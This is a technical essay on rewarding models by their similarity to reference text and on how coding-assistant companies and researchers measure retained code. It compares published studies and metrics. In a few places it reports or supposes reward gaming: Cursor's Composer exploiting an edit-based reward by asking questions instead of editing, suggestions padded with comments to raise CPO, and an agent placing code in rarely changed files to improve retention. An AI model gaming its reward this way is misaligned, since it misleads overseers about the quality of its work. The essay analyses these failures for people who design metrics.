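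A trainer can avoid this by predicting how users would edit the new draft, as the cost model in the previous section does, or by having users try each new model and waiting for their edits. Otherwise, experiments with independent references are a fair guide to what a model would learn from a log.

### Rewarding patches that resemble the merged one

Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, ran a large experiment of this kind at Meta. They collected public records of pull requests from GitHub (a pull request is a change that a developer proposes and a project's maintainers may merge). Each training example contained a description of a bug, the full text of the relevant files and the patch that the maintainers merged. The model, Llama 3.3 70B, had to reason about the bug and write its own patch, which received the reward

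```
R = −1         if the output has the wrong format
R = 2M / T     otherwise
```

Here T is the total number of characters in the two patches, and M is the number that a standard Python routine matches between them. Identical patches score 1 and patches with nothing in common score 0. When the routine finds as many matches as possible, the score equals 1 − D/T, where D is the edit distance with only insertions and deletions allowed. The routine takes the longest matching block first and then searches on either side of it, so it can miss some matches and give a slightly lower score.

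The reward compares patches rather than whole files because, if a developer changed three lines of a 500-line file, a model that left the file untouched would still match more than 99% of its lines.

In early experiments, the prompts contained only files that developers had changed, so the model learned to edit every file it was given. The researchers fixed this by adding related files that the developers had not changed.

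They evaluated the model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues where a patch counts only if it passes the project's tests. This measure is independent of the reward, which never involved running code. In the simplest comparison, each model received the right files and wrote one patch. The last column below divides the issues fixed by the share of answers in the correct format.

| | Right format | Issues fixed | Fixed, among answers in the right format |
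|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, untrained | 12.2% | 5.4% | 44% |
| The same, majority vote over 20 answers | 44.6% | 16.6% | 37% |
| Trained by imitation | 96.2% | 29.6% | 31% |
| Trained on similarity | 95.6% | 34.8% | 36% |

Most of the jump from 5.4% to 34.8% could come from the penalty for malformed output. The untrained model fixed a larger share of the issues on which it got the format right, but it may have managed the format mainly on easy issues, so the last column probably overstates its ability. The comparison with the imitation model is more informative because both models nearly always used the right format, and the model trained with the similarity reward scored about five points higher. Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the imitation model learned from synthetic explanations and general chat data as well as from the same pull requests.

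Wei and colleagues' main result was 41.0% on SWE-bench Verified, the best they knew of at the time for a model with fewer than 100 billion parameters. Their system wrote 500 patches for each issue and used tests it had generated itself to help choose one. With 20 patches per issue, it scored 33.6%. In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, partly because models had seen some of the problems in training. This undermines the absolute scores more than the comparison between two models trained from the same base.

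Training on patches didn't make the model worse at other tasks. Its score rose from 76.2% to 79.9% on a set of short programming tasks, and from about 61% to between 72% and 76% on questions about what a piece of code does. Its mathematics score rose from 63.2% to 73.7%, but the model already scored 70.9% without this training when Wei and colleagues also accepted answers in another format.

SWE-RL lists as a limitation that its reward for textual similarity may discourage the model from exploring different patches that work equally well. The paper doesn't measure how often this happened, but checking how many low-scoring patches pass the tests would be one way to do it.

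### Why partial credit helps

Wei and colleagues tried rewarding only exact matches, giving 1 for a patch identical to the merged one and 0 for any other well-formed patch. The model learned the format about as well as one rewarded for closeness but fixed fewer bugs, and its average reward was still close to zero at the end of training. Developers can fix the same bug in many ways, so the model almost never produced the exact text.

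This stalls learning because the algorithm learns only from differences in reward among patches for the same bug. The model wrote 16 patches per bug, and the algorithm made patches that scored above the group's average more probable and those below it less probable. If all 16 score zero, none becomes more or less probable. A model that succeeds 0.5% of the time produces at least one success in only about 8% of groups of 16 (1 − 0.995¹⁶), compared with 43% for a model that succeeds 3.5% of the time. A graded reward gives different scores to different failures, so nearly every group has differences to learn from.

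The film quotation experiment by Clay and colleagues shows how far this goes. Their graded reward was

```
R = max(0, 1 − D/n)
```

where D is the Levenshtein distance in characters and n is the length of the longer text. The earlier account of this experiment covered one model, but they trained several, which started out with different chances of producing the quotation:

| Model, before any special preparation | Success before training | After the exact-match reward | After the distance reward |
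|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.5% | 99.9% | over 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.5% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.3% | 0.7% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The model that already succeeded fairly often didn't need partial credit, because the exact-match reward started working after only about 40 training steps. Partial credit made a large difference for the model that started with a 0.5% success rate and a small one for the model that started at 0.3%. The largest model never produced the quotation in 10,000 samples before training, and neither reward helped it. Clay and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently dense and accurate reward can teach a model behaviour that it almost never shows at first, but the largest model's result suggests that distance to a string isn't always such a reward. Presumably all of that model's attempts were about equally far from the target. These are four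 different models, so the starting rate may not be the only thing that matters.

The researchers guess that an exact match earns too little more than a near match, and the formula shows how small the difference can be. The quotation has 68 characters and spells "youre" without an apostrophe. A model that adds the apostrophe scores 1 − 1/69, or 0.986, so removing it would gain only 0.014. Such a small difference hardly matters in an email, but a single character can decide whether a program works, and the reward for getting that character right shrinks as the program gets longer.

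Success in this experiment meant reproducing the target, so the experiment explains a mechanism but provides no evidence that closeness makes text better. In a user's log, the model has usually already written something usable, and the remaining edits may be small. Partial credit is then less useful, and getting the last few characters right matters more.

### Similarity rewards compared with tests

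Code can instead be rewarded by running it against tests. A program that passes good tests gets full reward however it is written, so a loop and an equivalent call to `sum` score the same. But running code from thousands of projects is slow, and many projects are hard to set up, so researchers keep returning to similarity to the human's version.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training a family of general reasoning models, gives exactly this reason. According to the report, earlier groups that ran model-written patches in isolated environments had been limited to about 10,000 training examples. Its own reward compares the model's patch with the developer's without running either, but relies much less on the text:

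- 1 if the patch matches the developer's exactly
- 0 if it leaves the original code unchanged
- −1 if the software can't parse it
- otherwise, the probability that a second language model answers "yes" when asked whether the two patches mean the same thing

The second model, Kimi-Dev-72B, can in principle recognise that a loop and `sum` do the same job. After this stage of training, the share of SWE-bench Verified issues that three models fixed rose by 3.5 to 5.6 percentage points, and the best model went from 39.6% to 43.1%. Tests decided whether an issue was fixed, so the models did more than learn to produce patches that the judge scored highly. The report's formula still needs a trustworthy patch for the judge to compare with, and a merged patch is a better candidate than whatever a user kept, because maintainers have at least agreed to merge it.

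In *Beyond Execution*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) directly compared rewards based on similarity with rewards based on tests. They trained two diffusion language models, which start from a row of masked tokens and fill them in over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Their similarity reward compared the model's code with a reference solution, combining the overlap in short runs of tokens with the overlap in grammatical structure, so it was not an edit distance. They also tried three rewards that need neither tests nor a reference: whether a program could extract any code from the answer, whether the code was grammatical, and the score from Pylint, a tool that looks for errors and bad style without running the code.

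The table gives the results for DiffuCoder, one of the models. HumanEval and MBPP contain problems that call for short functions, and LiveCodeBench contains harder problems. A problem counts as solved only if three separate answers all pass every test.

| Reward in training | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing tests | 53.9 | 60.8 | 14.9 |
| Similarity to a reference | 65.7 | 60.2 | 13.8 |
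| Pylint score | 67.1 | 61.7 | 15.5 |
| Code is grammatical | 52.0 | 58.3 | 7.3 |
| Answer contains code | 65.2 | 57.7 | 14.0 |

Rewarding similarity beats rewarding test results by almost 12 points on HumanEval. But rewarding the model just for including some code in its answer does nearly as well there, and slightly better than similarity on LiveCodeBench. So most of the apparent benefit of similarity on HumanEval may have nothing to do with resembling a good solution. Similarity clearly beats this minimal reward only on MBPP, by 2.5 points. With the other model, Dream-Coder, the LiveCodeBench scores were 8.1 for the minimal reward, 7.5 for similarity and 3.6 for tests.

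Tests were also at a disadvantage here. Ouyang and colleagues split the problems into easy, medium and hard by how often a model solved them, and these results come from training on the hardest third or so. Almost no answer passed, so the test reward stayed near zero and training stalled, as it did with exact matches. When they trained on the easy problems, similarity gave the best HumanEval score of the five rewards, and they conclude that it suits easier tasks. But that score, 63.2, was lower than the one similarity achieved after training on the hard problems. Similarity seems to have ranked first because the other rewards' scores fell.

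Mixtures of several rewards gave the best results on medium problems in both MBPP and LiveCodeBench. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, recommends keeping tests as the main reward where they exist and adding similarity as partial credit when few answers pass. Where nothing can be run, it accepts similarity as a substitute but warns against treating it as evidence that the code is correct. This seems right, and it suggests that a coding assistant could use edit distance to rank drafts that all pass or all fail, without overriding the test results.

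### Text that nobody can run

An email or a translation has no tests to pass, so a trainer has to rely on human judgement or a stand-in for it. Translation researchers worked on this problem for several years before chat assistants. *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (2017) considers a system that produces one translation and receives only a score for it, never a better version. ("Bandit" refers to this restriction, because a gambler learns only what the chosen slot machine pays out.) The scores were simulated, with noise added to imitate human ratings, and the system could still learn from them.

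Simulated raters usually score an output by comparing it with an existing reference translation, so a system that improves in such an experiment has learned to approach an independent reference. Later work, much of it by Julia Kreutzer, Stefan Riezler and colleagues, looked for more informative feedback. *Interactive-Predictive Neural Machine Translation through Reinforcement and Imitation* (2019) combines learning from rewards with learning from examples while the translator and the system work together, and *Correct Me If You Can* (2020) studies error corrections alongside markings that only point out the errors. Corrections and markings both identify which words were wrong, which a single score for the whole sentence can't do.

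In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) use edits to train a reward model to recognise what editing improves, rather than rewarding closeness to an edited text. The model can score any new paragraph without a reference, which avoids the problem of comparing new text with a final version edited from an older draft.

The researchers used 1,282 paragraphs of fiction and non-fiction written by language models. A professional writer had edited each one, usually in about eight places, and both versions had quality scores from 1 to 10. The researchers trained the reward model both to pick the edited paragraph from each pair and to predict the score of a single paragraph. The training didn't use the number of edits, so one crucial change could raise a paragraph's score more than twenty trivial ones.

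To test the result, they assembled 4,729 judgements from five sources about which of two texts was better written. Averaged over the sources, the best reward model agreed with 74.3% of the judgements, OpenAI's o3 with 64.3%, and GPT-4o, without examples, with 40.9%. Agreement varied widely between sources. On one source, which pairs human writing with AI writing, the reward model was right 99.8% of the time, but a commercial AI-text detector, which does not assess quality, was right every time. Without that source, the reward model's average falls to about 68%. Every unedited paragraph in the training pairs was pure AI output, so the reward model may partly have learned to recognise AI prose.

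The more convincing test asked professional writers. For each of 100 drafts by GPT-4o or Llama, Chakrabarty and colleagues had a model produce 20 revised versions, and discarded any that the reward model scored below the draft. Nine writers then ranked three texts without being asked to use any particular criterion beyond overall quality:

| | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|
| Revision with the highest score | 1.58 |
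| Revision picked at random | 2.09 |
| Original draft | 2.26 |

So the reward model added more than the revising did. The size of the difference between its scores was also reasonably informative. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring of two texts only 55% of the time when the scores differed by half a point or less, and 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points.

Still, the researchers used the reward only to choose among 20 finished texts, not to train a writing model. A model that trains on the reward for thousands of steps has many more chances to find prose that scores well but reads badly.

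The LM Arena result probably matters most for an assistant. On that site, ordinary visitors compare two responses, and the reward model agreed with their choices 51.0% of the time, which is no better than chance. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that these votes are broader and noisier than expert judgements. They may be right, but an assistant's users are much more like those visitors than like professional writers. To learn users' preferences, a developer would have to train on the users' own edits. A log of those edits contains no quality scores, and if it resembles the British tutors' log, about three quarters of its drafts are unedited.

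## What do coding assistants count as kept code?

GitHub, Cursor and Codeium have published figures on how much of their assistants' code users accept or keep, but none of these figures is an edit distance. The retention rate, which is the share of a draft still present in the kept version, falls when the user removes or changes code but not when the user adds code that the draft should have contained. If a programmer keeps a ten-line draft intact and adds 20 missing lines, the line diff is 20 but the retention rate is 100%.

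A company might use such a figure to train a model, to choose between versions of a product, or to advertise. The companies' posts explain the last two uses fairly well but cover training in much less detail. None of the companies publishes a full reward formula.

### Retained characters

GitHub Copilot's completion feature suggests code at the cursor while a programmer types. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, a new model for this feature gives users 20% more "accepted and retained characters", and its acceptance rate (the share of shown suggestions that users accept) is 12% higher. Retained characters are ones the user accepted and didn't later delete. GitHub doesn't say how much later, or whether the 20% figure is based on an average per suggestion shown, per suggestion accepted or per user.

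This makes the 20% hard to interpret. If it is an average over all suggestions shown, more than half of the gain comes from users accepting more often, and each accepted suggestion leaves only about 7% more characters in the code (1.20 / 1.12 = 1.07). If it is an average over accepted suggestions, each one leaves 20% more characters.

The number of retained characters can rise even when users keep a smaller share of each suggestion, so the figure doesn't establish GitHub's explanation that more of each suggestion stays in the final code. For example, if users go from keeping 80 characters of each accepted 100-character suggestion to keeping 96 of each accepted 150-character suggestion, retained characters rise by 20% but the retention rate falls from 80% to 64%.

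GitHub uses the measure to choose between models. It runs A/B tests, which give different versions to comparable groups of users, and ships a model only if the improvements are statistically significant. The 20% figure also serves as advertising, since it appears near the top of the announcement. GitHub says it used to optimise Copilot for acceptance rate, which can favour short and simple suggestions, and now also optimises for retained characters. But it describes its reinforcement learning reward only as quality, relevance and helpfulness, where "helpfulness" includes less manual effort. Retained characters may be part of that reward, or GitHub may only use them to compare finished models.

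### Keep Rate and live training

Cursor makes a code editor with an agent that can change many files at once. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz define Cursor's Keep Rate as the fraction of the agent's proposed code changes that remain in the user's codebase "after fixed intervals of time". They don't say how long the intervals are, or whether the fraction is measured in lines, characters or whole edits. Since the definition starts from proposed changes, a change that the user rejects immediately presumably lowers the rate too, so Keep Rate would combine acceptance with later retention.

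Heule and Katz use Keep Rate in A/B tests of the harness, the software that supplies the model's instructions, tools and context. They take a low rate to mean that users had to correct the code themselves or ask the agent to fix it. They also use a language model to check users' replies for signs of satisfaction. If a user pastes in an error report, for instance, the code probably didn't work. In one A/B test, using a more expensive model to summarise earlier context made almost no difference to the agent's quality, so Cursor dropped the idea.

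In a second Cursor post, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company trains its own coding model, Composer, on live use. Cursor deploys a version of the model, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model's parameters, checks the result on a set of tests and deploys it. The cycle takes about five hours, so users respond to the current version or one very close to it. This largely avoids the problem of comparing a new model's drafts with edits of an old model's drafts.

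In an A/B test, the share or number of agent edits that persisted in the codebase rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The post doesn't specify whether these are relative changes or percentage points. If 80% of edits persisted before, a relative increase would bring the figure to 81.8%, and a percentage-point increase would bring it to 82.3%. The post also doesn't give a margin of error or specify how long an edit must remain to count as persisting.

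These are results of the training and don't show that persistence was the reward. Jackson and colleagues write that part of the reward comes from the edits Composer makes, and that Composer learned to exploit this part by asking questions instead of editing. They don't explain how they score an edit. Users usually respond within an hour of a suggested edit, and the team wants to train each version on responses to that version. The reward could therefore depend on whether the code was still there an hour later, but is unlikely to depend on whether it was still there after a month.

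### Characters per opportunity

Codeium, a coding assistant later renamed Windsurf, proposed a measure for autocomplete that it said nobody could game. Nick, in *The Golden Metrics*, defines characters per opportunity (CPO) as a product:

```
CPO =   attempt rate           attempts / opportunities
      × feedback rate          suggestions shown / attempts
      × acceptance rate        suggestions accepted / suggestions shown
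      × average tokens per accepted suggestion
      × average characters per token
```

An opportunity is any action in the editor, such as typing or deleting a character. The intermediate terms cancel, so characters per opportunity (CPO) is the number of accepted characters divided by the number of opportunities. Codeium's CPO was 1.27.

Because CPO multiplies several factors, it is harder to game than acceptance rate alone. A company can raise its acceptance rate by showing only the suggestions it is most confident about, but it then loses characters elsewhere in the formula. Nick reports that about a third of opportunities occur in the middle of a line, where suggestions are harder to get right, and that other tools offered nothing there. Codeium also tried a model with 60% more parameters. The acceptance rate rose by several percentage points, but the model was so slow that programmers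 often typed on before the suggestion appeared, and CPO fell. Because of this drop, Codeium worked on making the model faster.

But the formula stops at acceptance. Imagine two tools, each with 100 opportunities:

| | Suggestions accepted | Characters in each | Characters the user later deletes from each | CPO | Retained characters per opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 10 | 15 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
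| Tool B | 8 | 40 | 30 | 3.2 | 0.8 |

Tool B has more than twice the CPO of tool A, but its users keep about half as much of its code. They may accept a long suggestion because the first line is right, then delete the rest. A model could also raise CPO by padding its suggestions with comments, as long as people still accept them. CPO can therefore be gamed, though not by the tricks that work on acceptance rate.

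Nick deliberately leaves out later editing. He argues that code a programmer takes from the editor's older, non-AI autocomplete shouldn't count against the assistant, which might have suggested the same thing. That seems fair, but it doesn't explain why characters the programmer accepted and then deleted should count in the assistant's favour.

Nick's second measure, percentage of code written (PCW), does account for deletions. PCW is the share of characters in newly committed code that Codeium attributes to accepted suggestions. Codeium reports a PCW of 44.6%. If programmers only typed single characters and accepted suggestions, a CPO of 1.27 would correspond to a PCW of 1.27 / 2.27, or 56%. The measured figure is lower because of edits, deletions and code from other sources, but Nick doesn't give their proportions.

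PCW's denominator is all the new code, so it isn't a retention rate either. A tool that makes few suggestions would have a low PCW even if every suggestion survived. Codeium uses CPO to make development decisions and both measures to advertise. Nick claims that competitors have a lower CPO at the ends of lines, but acknowledges that Codeium doesn't know their figures. The post doesn't mention training a model on either measure.

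### One history, five retention rates

Suppose an agent adds a ten-line function that calculates the total of an order. Over the next two months, the following happens:

1. An automatic formatter changes the spacing on four lines.
2. A programmer moves the file to another folder.
3. The user notices that the function fails on an empty order, and the agent rewrites two other lines to fix this.
4. The company changes its discount policy, and a programmer replaces another two lines.

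How much of the agent's code did the user keep? The answer depends on the rule:

| Rule | Retention rate |
|---|---|
| Look for each line in its original file, at its original line number | 0% |
| Follow lines when they move, and count every change to their text | 20% |
| Also ignore formatting | 60% |
| Also ignore changes in requirements | 80% |
| Also count the agent's own rewrites as kept code | 100% |

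The fourth rule is probably the most useful for training, because it counts as lost only the two lines that were wrong. It is also the hardest to apply, because somebody has to work out why each line changed. Under the last rule, the score doesn't reflect the only defect in the function. If the logging system takes its snapshot an hour after the agent finishes, before any of the code has changed, every rule gives 100%.

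Cursor's description of Keep Rate suggests that the metric counts code the agent had to fix as lost, which is sensible. The posts don't explain how any of the three companies handles the other cases.

### Following merged code for months

Public projects keep their full history, so researchers can test different rules on the same code. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) examined the worry that projects merge code from agents and then soon rewrite it. They used AIDev, a dataset that labels pull requests by the agent that made them, and followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 projects, each for at least five months. Slightly more than half of the pull requests came from agents. They counted a line as surviving until a later commit changed or deleted it.

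A hazard ratio summarises the comparison between agent and human code. The hazard is the rate at which unchanged lines get changed at a given moment, and the ratio is the hazard for agent lines divided by the hazard for human lines. If 10 of every 1,000 unchanged human lines get changed in a week, a hazard ratio of 0.83 means that about 8 of every 1,000 unchanged agent lines get changed that week. A ratio below 1 means that agent code lasts longer.

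The main estimate was a hazard ratio of 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.93). It compares agent code only with human code in the same project, and it gives every pull request the same total weight, however many lines it adds. Rahman and colleagues give an example of 100 pull requests to show why the weighting matters. One adds 10,000 lines, which somebody reformats a week later, and the other 99 add ten lines each, which nobody changes. The share of code that has changed is 91% if every line counts equally, but 1% if every pull request does. When they counted every line equally in the real data, the hazard ratio was 0.91 (0.69 to 1.20), so there was no clear difference between agent and human code.

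Companies also have to choose between a count and a fraction. Retained characters are a count, so a suggestion of 1,000 characters can contribute a hundred times as much as one of ten. Keep Rate is the fraction of each set of changes that remains in the code. If Cursor averages these fractions, a one-line fix counts as much as a new module.

The result also depends on when the code is checked. In the first 14 days after a merge, the hazard ratio was 1.01, so agent and human lines changed at about the same rate. It fell to 0.85 between day 14 and day 90, and to 0.65 after that.

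Differences in merge dates also complicate the comparison between agent and human code. Rahman and colleagues group Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code together because a developer supervises them, and this group had a hazard ratio of 0.76. But the median merge date was 18 June 2025 for these agents' pull requests and 9 April for human ones. When the researchers compared only code that the same project had merged in the same month, the ratio was 0.96, with an interval from 0.74 to 1.24. This weakens the main result but doesn't refute it, because most projects had too little of both kinds of code in any one month for a precise estimate.

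### Which findings hold up

The same researchers, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, went back to the data and varied nine measurement choices in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026). These include most of the choices in the example of the order function, so the study shows roughly how large each effect is in practice.

Moved code causes the largest errors. One common method looks for each line at its original line number and treats a missing file as deleted. In a sample of the lines, this method counted 64.5% of human-written lines as changed, while a method that follows lines through moves and renames counted 29.0%. Rahman and colleagues checked 299 lines by hand and estimated that 36% of the changes found by the line-number method were real, compared with 99% for the other method. Even the better method misses some changes, often because an identical line exists elsewhere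 in the file. A company that searches the codebase for the text of an accepted suggestion would have the same problem with common lines such as `return result`.

Copies of third-party libraries and the output of build tools can also distort the comparison, because projects often store these files and replace them wholesale. In this dataset, 96% of such lines came from human pull requests, most of them from a single file. Including them made human code look much less durable. The hazard ratio for supervised agents across all projects was about 0.38 with these lines and 0.89 without them. An assistant's log may need a similar filter, because agents can run commands that generate files.

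About 19% of the edits to a line's content changed only whitespace. In one project, a single commit restyled 128 lines written by Devin, an agent that developers give whole tasks. The researchers therefore tried a stricter definition, which counts a change only if it alters the structure of the surrounding function, so it ignores changes to names, values and formatting. Under this definition, the commit changed 17 lines instead of 128. But the definition also misses some real corrections, such as a change from `price * 0.9` to `price * 0.8`, which alters what every customer pays.

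Rewrites by the agent itself turned out to be fairly rare. People made 87.7% of the commits that modified agent code. Devin, however, often returned to its own code quickly, and made about a quarter of the commits that modified it within a week of the merge. In a sample of 20 such commits, 14 continued the original work or belonged to a series of similar tasks. So an early rewrite by the agent doesn't always mean that the first version was wrong. (These are merged pull requests, and a user chatting with an agent in an editor may well ask for corrections far more often.)

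A company can work out who wrote the code more easily than outsiders can, because it can record each accepted suggestion, while they rely on branch names and labels. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman and colleagues inspected 325 pull requests that AIDev attributes to agents. The agent had made all the substantive changes in 67% of them, an agent and a person had both made some in 22%, and a person had made all of them in 6%. In a sample of 200 pull requests labelled human, an estimated 5.5% showed signs of AI use, and code pasted from a chat window would leave no trace.

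The second study combines the choices into 88 analyses, 44 for supervised agents and 44 for Devin. The table shows how many analyses found a statistically significant difference from human code in either direction.

| | Agent code lasts longer | No clear difference | Agent code changes sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised agents | 24 | 19 | 1 |
| Devin | 1 | 40 | 3 |
| Supervised agents, if every line is independent | 42 | 0 | 2 |
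| Devin, if every line is independent | 16 | 6 | 22 |

In the bottom two rows, the analysis treats each line as separate evidence, which is a mistake because one commit can change thousands of lines in a project at once. The top two rows account for this by treating the project as the unit that varies. With lines treated as independent, a researcher could have reported almost any result about Devin as statistically significant.

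The results for supervised agents mostly point in the same direction as the first study's. Of the 44 estimates, 42 favour the agents, and more are significant than chance would produce. Most of this evidence comes from Copilot, whose lines were about a third less likely to change at any moment than human lines in the same projects. The results for Codex, Cursor and Claude Code were individually inconclusive.

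The data don't show whether projects change Devin's code at a higher or lower rate than human code. One pull request supplied 42% of Devin's lines, and only 5% of those lines were changed. Removing it raised the hazard ratio across projects from 0.90 to 1.42, though neither figure differs clearly from 1. Only 31 projects contained both Devin's code and human code, so the comparison within projects could have detected only a difference of roughly threefold or larger.

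### The studies that report more churn

Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, reached a less favourable conclusion from a much larger sample. They collected about 110,000 pull requests from June to August 2025, covering Codex, Claude Code, Copilot, Devin and Google's agent Jules, and report that agent code goes through more churn over time than human code. (Churn is the amount of later change to code that is already there.)

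Part of the disagreement comes from the method. As Rahman and colleagues describe it, Popescu and colleagues took the first commit of each pull request and checked whether the lines it added were unchanged up to three weeks later, which is a short period. Human commits kept all their lines more often than any agent's commits did, but the differences were small. When Rahman and colleagues counted each line equally in their own data, human code was also slightly ahead after 30 days, with 90.4% of lines unchanged compared with about 88.5% for agents. The order reversed after 45 to 60 days, and by the end human code had changed more, though these differences were too small to be conclusive.

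The other likely reason is the choice of projects. Popescu and colleagues found that agents do most of their work in projects with very few stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks), unlike people. Rahman and colleagues approximated the three-week comparison on their own data, with all projects pooled:

| | Lines unchanged after three weeks |
|---|---|
| Copilot | 96.1% |
| Codex | 93.2% |
| Human | 91.7% |
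| Devin | 88.6% |
| Claude Code | 81.8% |
| Cursor | 77.2% |

Claude Code and Devin fall below human code here, as in the larger study, but Copilot and Codex don't. When code is compared only within the same project, the one clear difference left is that Copilot's code does better than human code. This suggests that a pooled comparison partly measures how quickly different projects change their code, though Popescu and colleagues may still be right about their own, broader sample.

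Kraishan's *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) shows how dividing by size can change a comparison between agents and humans. For each of 26,283 merged pull requests, it counts later commits over 90 days to the file that the pull request changed most. Claude Code's pull requests barely differed from human ones by this count, but had the lowest churn of any group when the count was divided by the size of the pull request. Dividing by size makes sense if larger changes need more upkeep, but it also favours an agent that writes more lines to do the same job.

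### Does surviving code mean good code?

Programmers often change good code, for instance to add a feature, and bad code can survive for years if nobody runs it. In their second study, Rahman and colleagues used language models to classify the commits that modified agent and human code, to see how often a change meant that something was wrong. The models agreed with human labels about as well as two people agreed with each other. After correction for the models' errors, about one commit in four fixed a defect, for both agent and human code. A reward that treats every changed line as a failure would therefore usually be wrong about why the line changed.

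Two sets of code with the same overall survival rate can also differ in how many bugs people had to fix. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed code in 182 projects for up to a year. Agent-written lines changed at about the same rate as human-written lines overall, but they received bug fixes at a 49% higher rate. After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent-written lines and 2.7% of human-written lines.

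The higher rate of bug fixes is less settled than the overall rate, because it depends on identifying which commits fix bugs. In a similar analysis of their own data, Rahman and colleagues got a hazard ratio for corrective changes of 0.68 with one way of classifying commits and 1.37 with another, neither clearly different from 1. But Xia and Miller's classifier agreed almost perfectly with the hand labels on a sample of 100 commits, while the keyword rules behind the 0.68 were much less accurate on the commits Rahman and colleagues had labelled. The higher rate may well be real, at least in the projects Xia and Miller studied.

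Where code goes also affects how long it lasts. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman and colleagues tried to predict which files touched by agents would later be modified. They measured accuracy as the chance of ranking a modified file above an unmodified one, which is 0.5 for guessing. A model given the file's code scored 0.70, while a simpler one given only the file's size and how often it had changed in the previous three months scored 0.78. In their second study, they found that lines in newly created files and in test files also lasted longer. An agent could therefore improve its retention rate without writing better code, by putting its code in new files or files that rarely change.

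These problems matter less for choosing between versions of an assistant than for training one. An A/B test assigns users randomly, so both groups face changing requirements and run automatic formatters, and a difference in retention is at least partly due to the product. The public studies have no random assignment, which is why the choice of projects affects their results so much. But training requires a reward for each draft, and a function deleted because its feature was cancelled gets the same low score as one that never worked. Jackson and colleagues describe their training objective as noisy and say that progress takes large batches of data. Large batches average out the noise from cancelled features, but they don't remove a systematic advantage for code in files that people rarely edit.

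## Does the signal favour short outputs?

A short draft gives the user fewer words to delete or correct, so a model trained to need less editing might learn to write less. But edit distance also counts the words the user adds to fill gaps in a short draft. Which effect is larger depends on the formula and on whether users fill those gaps.

The model should sometimes write less, for example by leaving out pleasantries that users keep cutting from their emails. But it might also drop material that users would have been glad to keep.

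### When one more token pays

The calculation below is simple arithmetic, not a published result. Suppose a draft could include one more token at a given position. Let p be the probability that the user would keep it, q that the user would replace it with a different token, and r that the user would delete it because nothing belongs there, so p + q + r = 1. Assume for now that if the draft leaves the token out, the user always inserts whatever is missing.

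| What belongs at this point | Probability | Levenshtein: include | Levenshtein: omit | Insertions and deletions only: include | Insertions and deletions only: omit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This token | p | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A different token | q | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Nothing | r | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Expected cost | | 1 − p | p + q | 2q + r | p + q |

Under Levenshtein distance, including the token lowers the expected edit distance when 1 − p is less than p + q, which simplifies to p > r. If only insertions and deletions are allowed, including it lowers the expected distance when 2q + r is less than p + q, which simplifies to p > 1/2.

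For example, suppose there is a 40% chance that the user wants an email to say "Monday", a 50% chance they want another day, and a 10% chance they want no day. Under Levenshtein distance, writing "Monday" takes 0.6 edits on average to correct and leaving the day out takes 0.9. With insertions and deletions only, writing "Monday" takes 1.1 and leaving the day out still takes 0.9.

Plain Levenshtein distance does not generally favour short outputs. It even encourages guessing wherever something probably belongs, because replacing a wrong token adds no more to the distance than inserting a missing one.

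A line diff applies the stricter threshold to whole lines and counts a line as kept only if nothing in it changes. Suppose a function certainly needs some version of a ten-token line, and each token in the model's version independently has a 93% chance of being right. The whole line then has only a 48% chance of surviving unchanged (0.93¹⁰). Including the line adds 1.03 line edits on average and omitting it adds 1, so omitting it scores slightly better. Measured in tokens, including the line adds an average of 0.7 edits and omitting it adds 10.

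We can't quite treat each token in real text separately, because leaving out one word can change which words belong next to it, and ending a draft early leaves out everything that would have followed. But the same thresholds apply to a whole sentence if the user keeps, replaces or deletes it as a unit.

### Users who don't fill the gaps

People may not notice an omission, because nothing on the screen draws attention to it. If a draft email tells a colleague that the meeting has moved to another room, the user might keep that sentence, but never think to add it if the draft leaves it out.

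Let s be the probability that the user supplies a missing token, and set q to zero to keep the formula short. Including the token then costs 1 − p, and omitting it costs s × p, so including it pays when

```
p > 1 / (1 + s)
```

With no replacements, both distances give this result. If users fill every gap (s = 1), the threshold is 0.5. If they fill one gap in four, it rises to 0.8. If they never fill gaps, including the token never improves the reward, because even a token the user is certain to keep scores the same as leaving it out.

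An autocomplete log can bring s close to zero even when the user is careful. If a programmer accepts half a line and types the rest, a log that tracks only the accepted text doesn't count the typing as an edit.

Users can also leave in text that they don't need. Let d be the probability that they delete an unneeded token, and let p now stand for the chance that the token belongs in the draft. The threshold becomes

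```
p > d / (d + s)
```

If users fill 25% of gaps but delete only 10% of unneeded text, the threshold for including a passage falls to a 0.29 probability that it is needed. The signal then favours long drafts, because these users repair omissions more often than they delete padding.

### Shares, counts and divisors

Suppose a model can write ten tokens that each have a 95% chance of surviving, or the same ten followed by ten more that each have a 60% chance.

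| | Ten tokens | Twenty tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Retention rate | 95% | 77.5% |
| Expected kept tokens | 9.5 | 15.5 |
| Expected deleted tokens | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Kept minus deleted | 9 | 11 |
| Kept minus twice the deleted | 8.5 | 6.5 |

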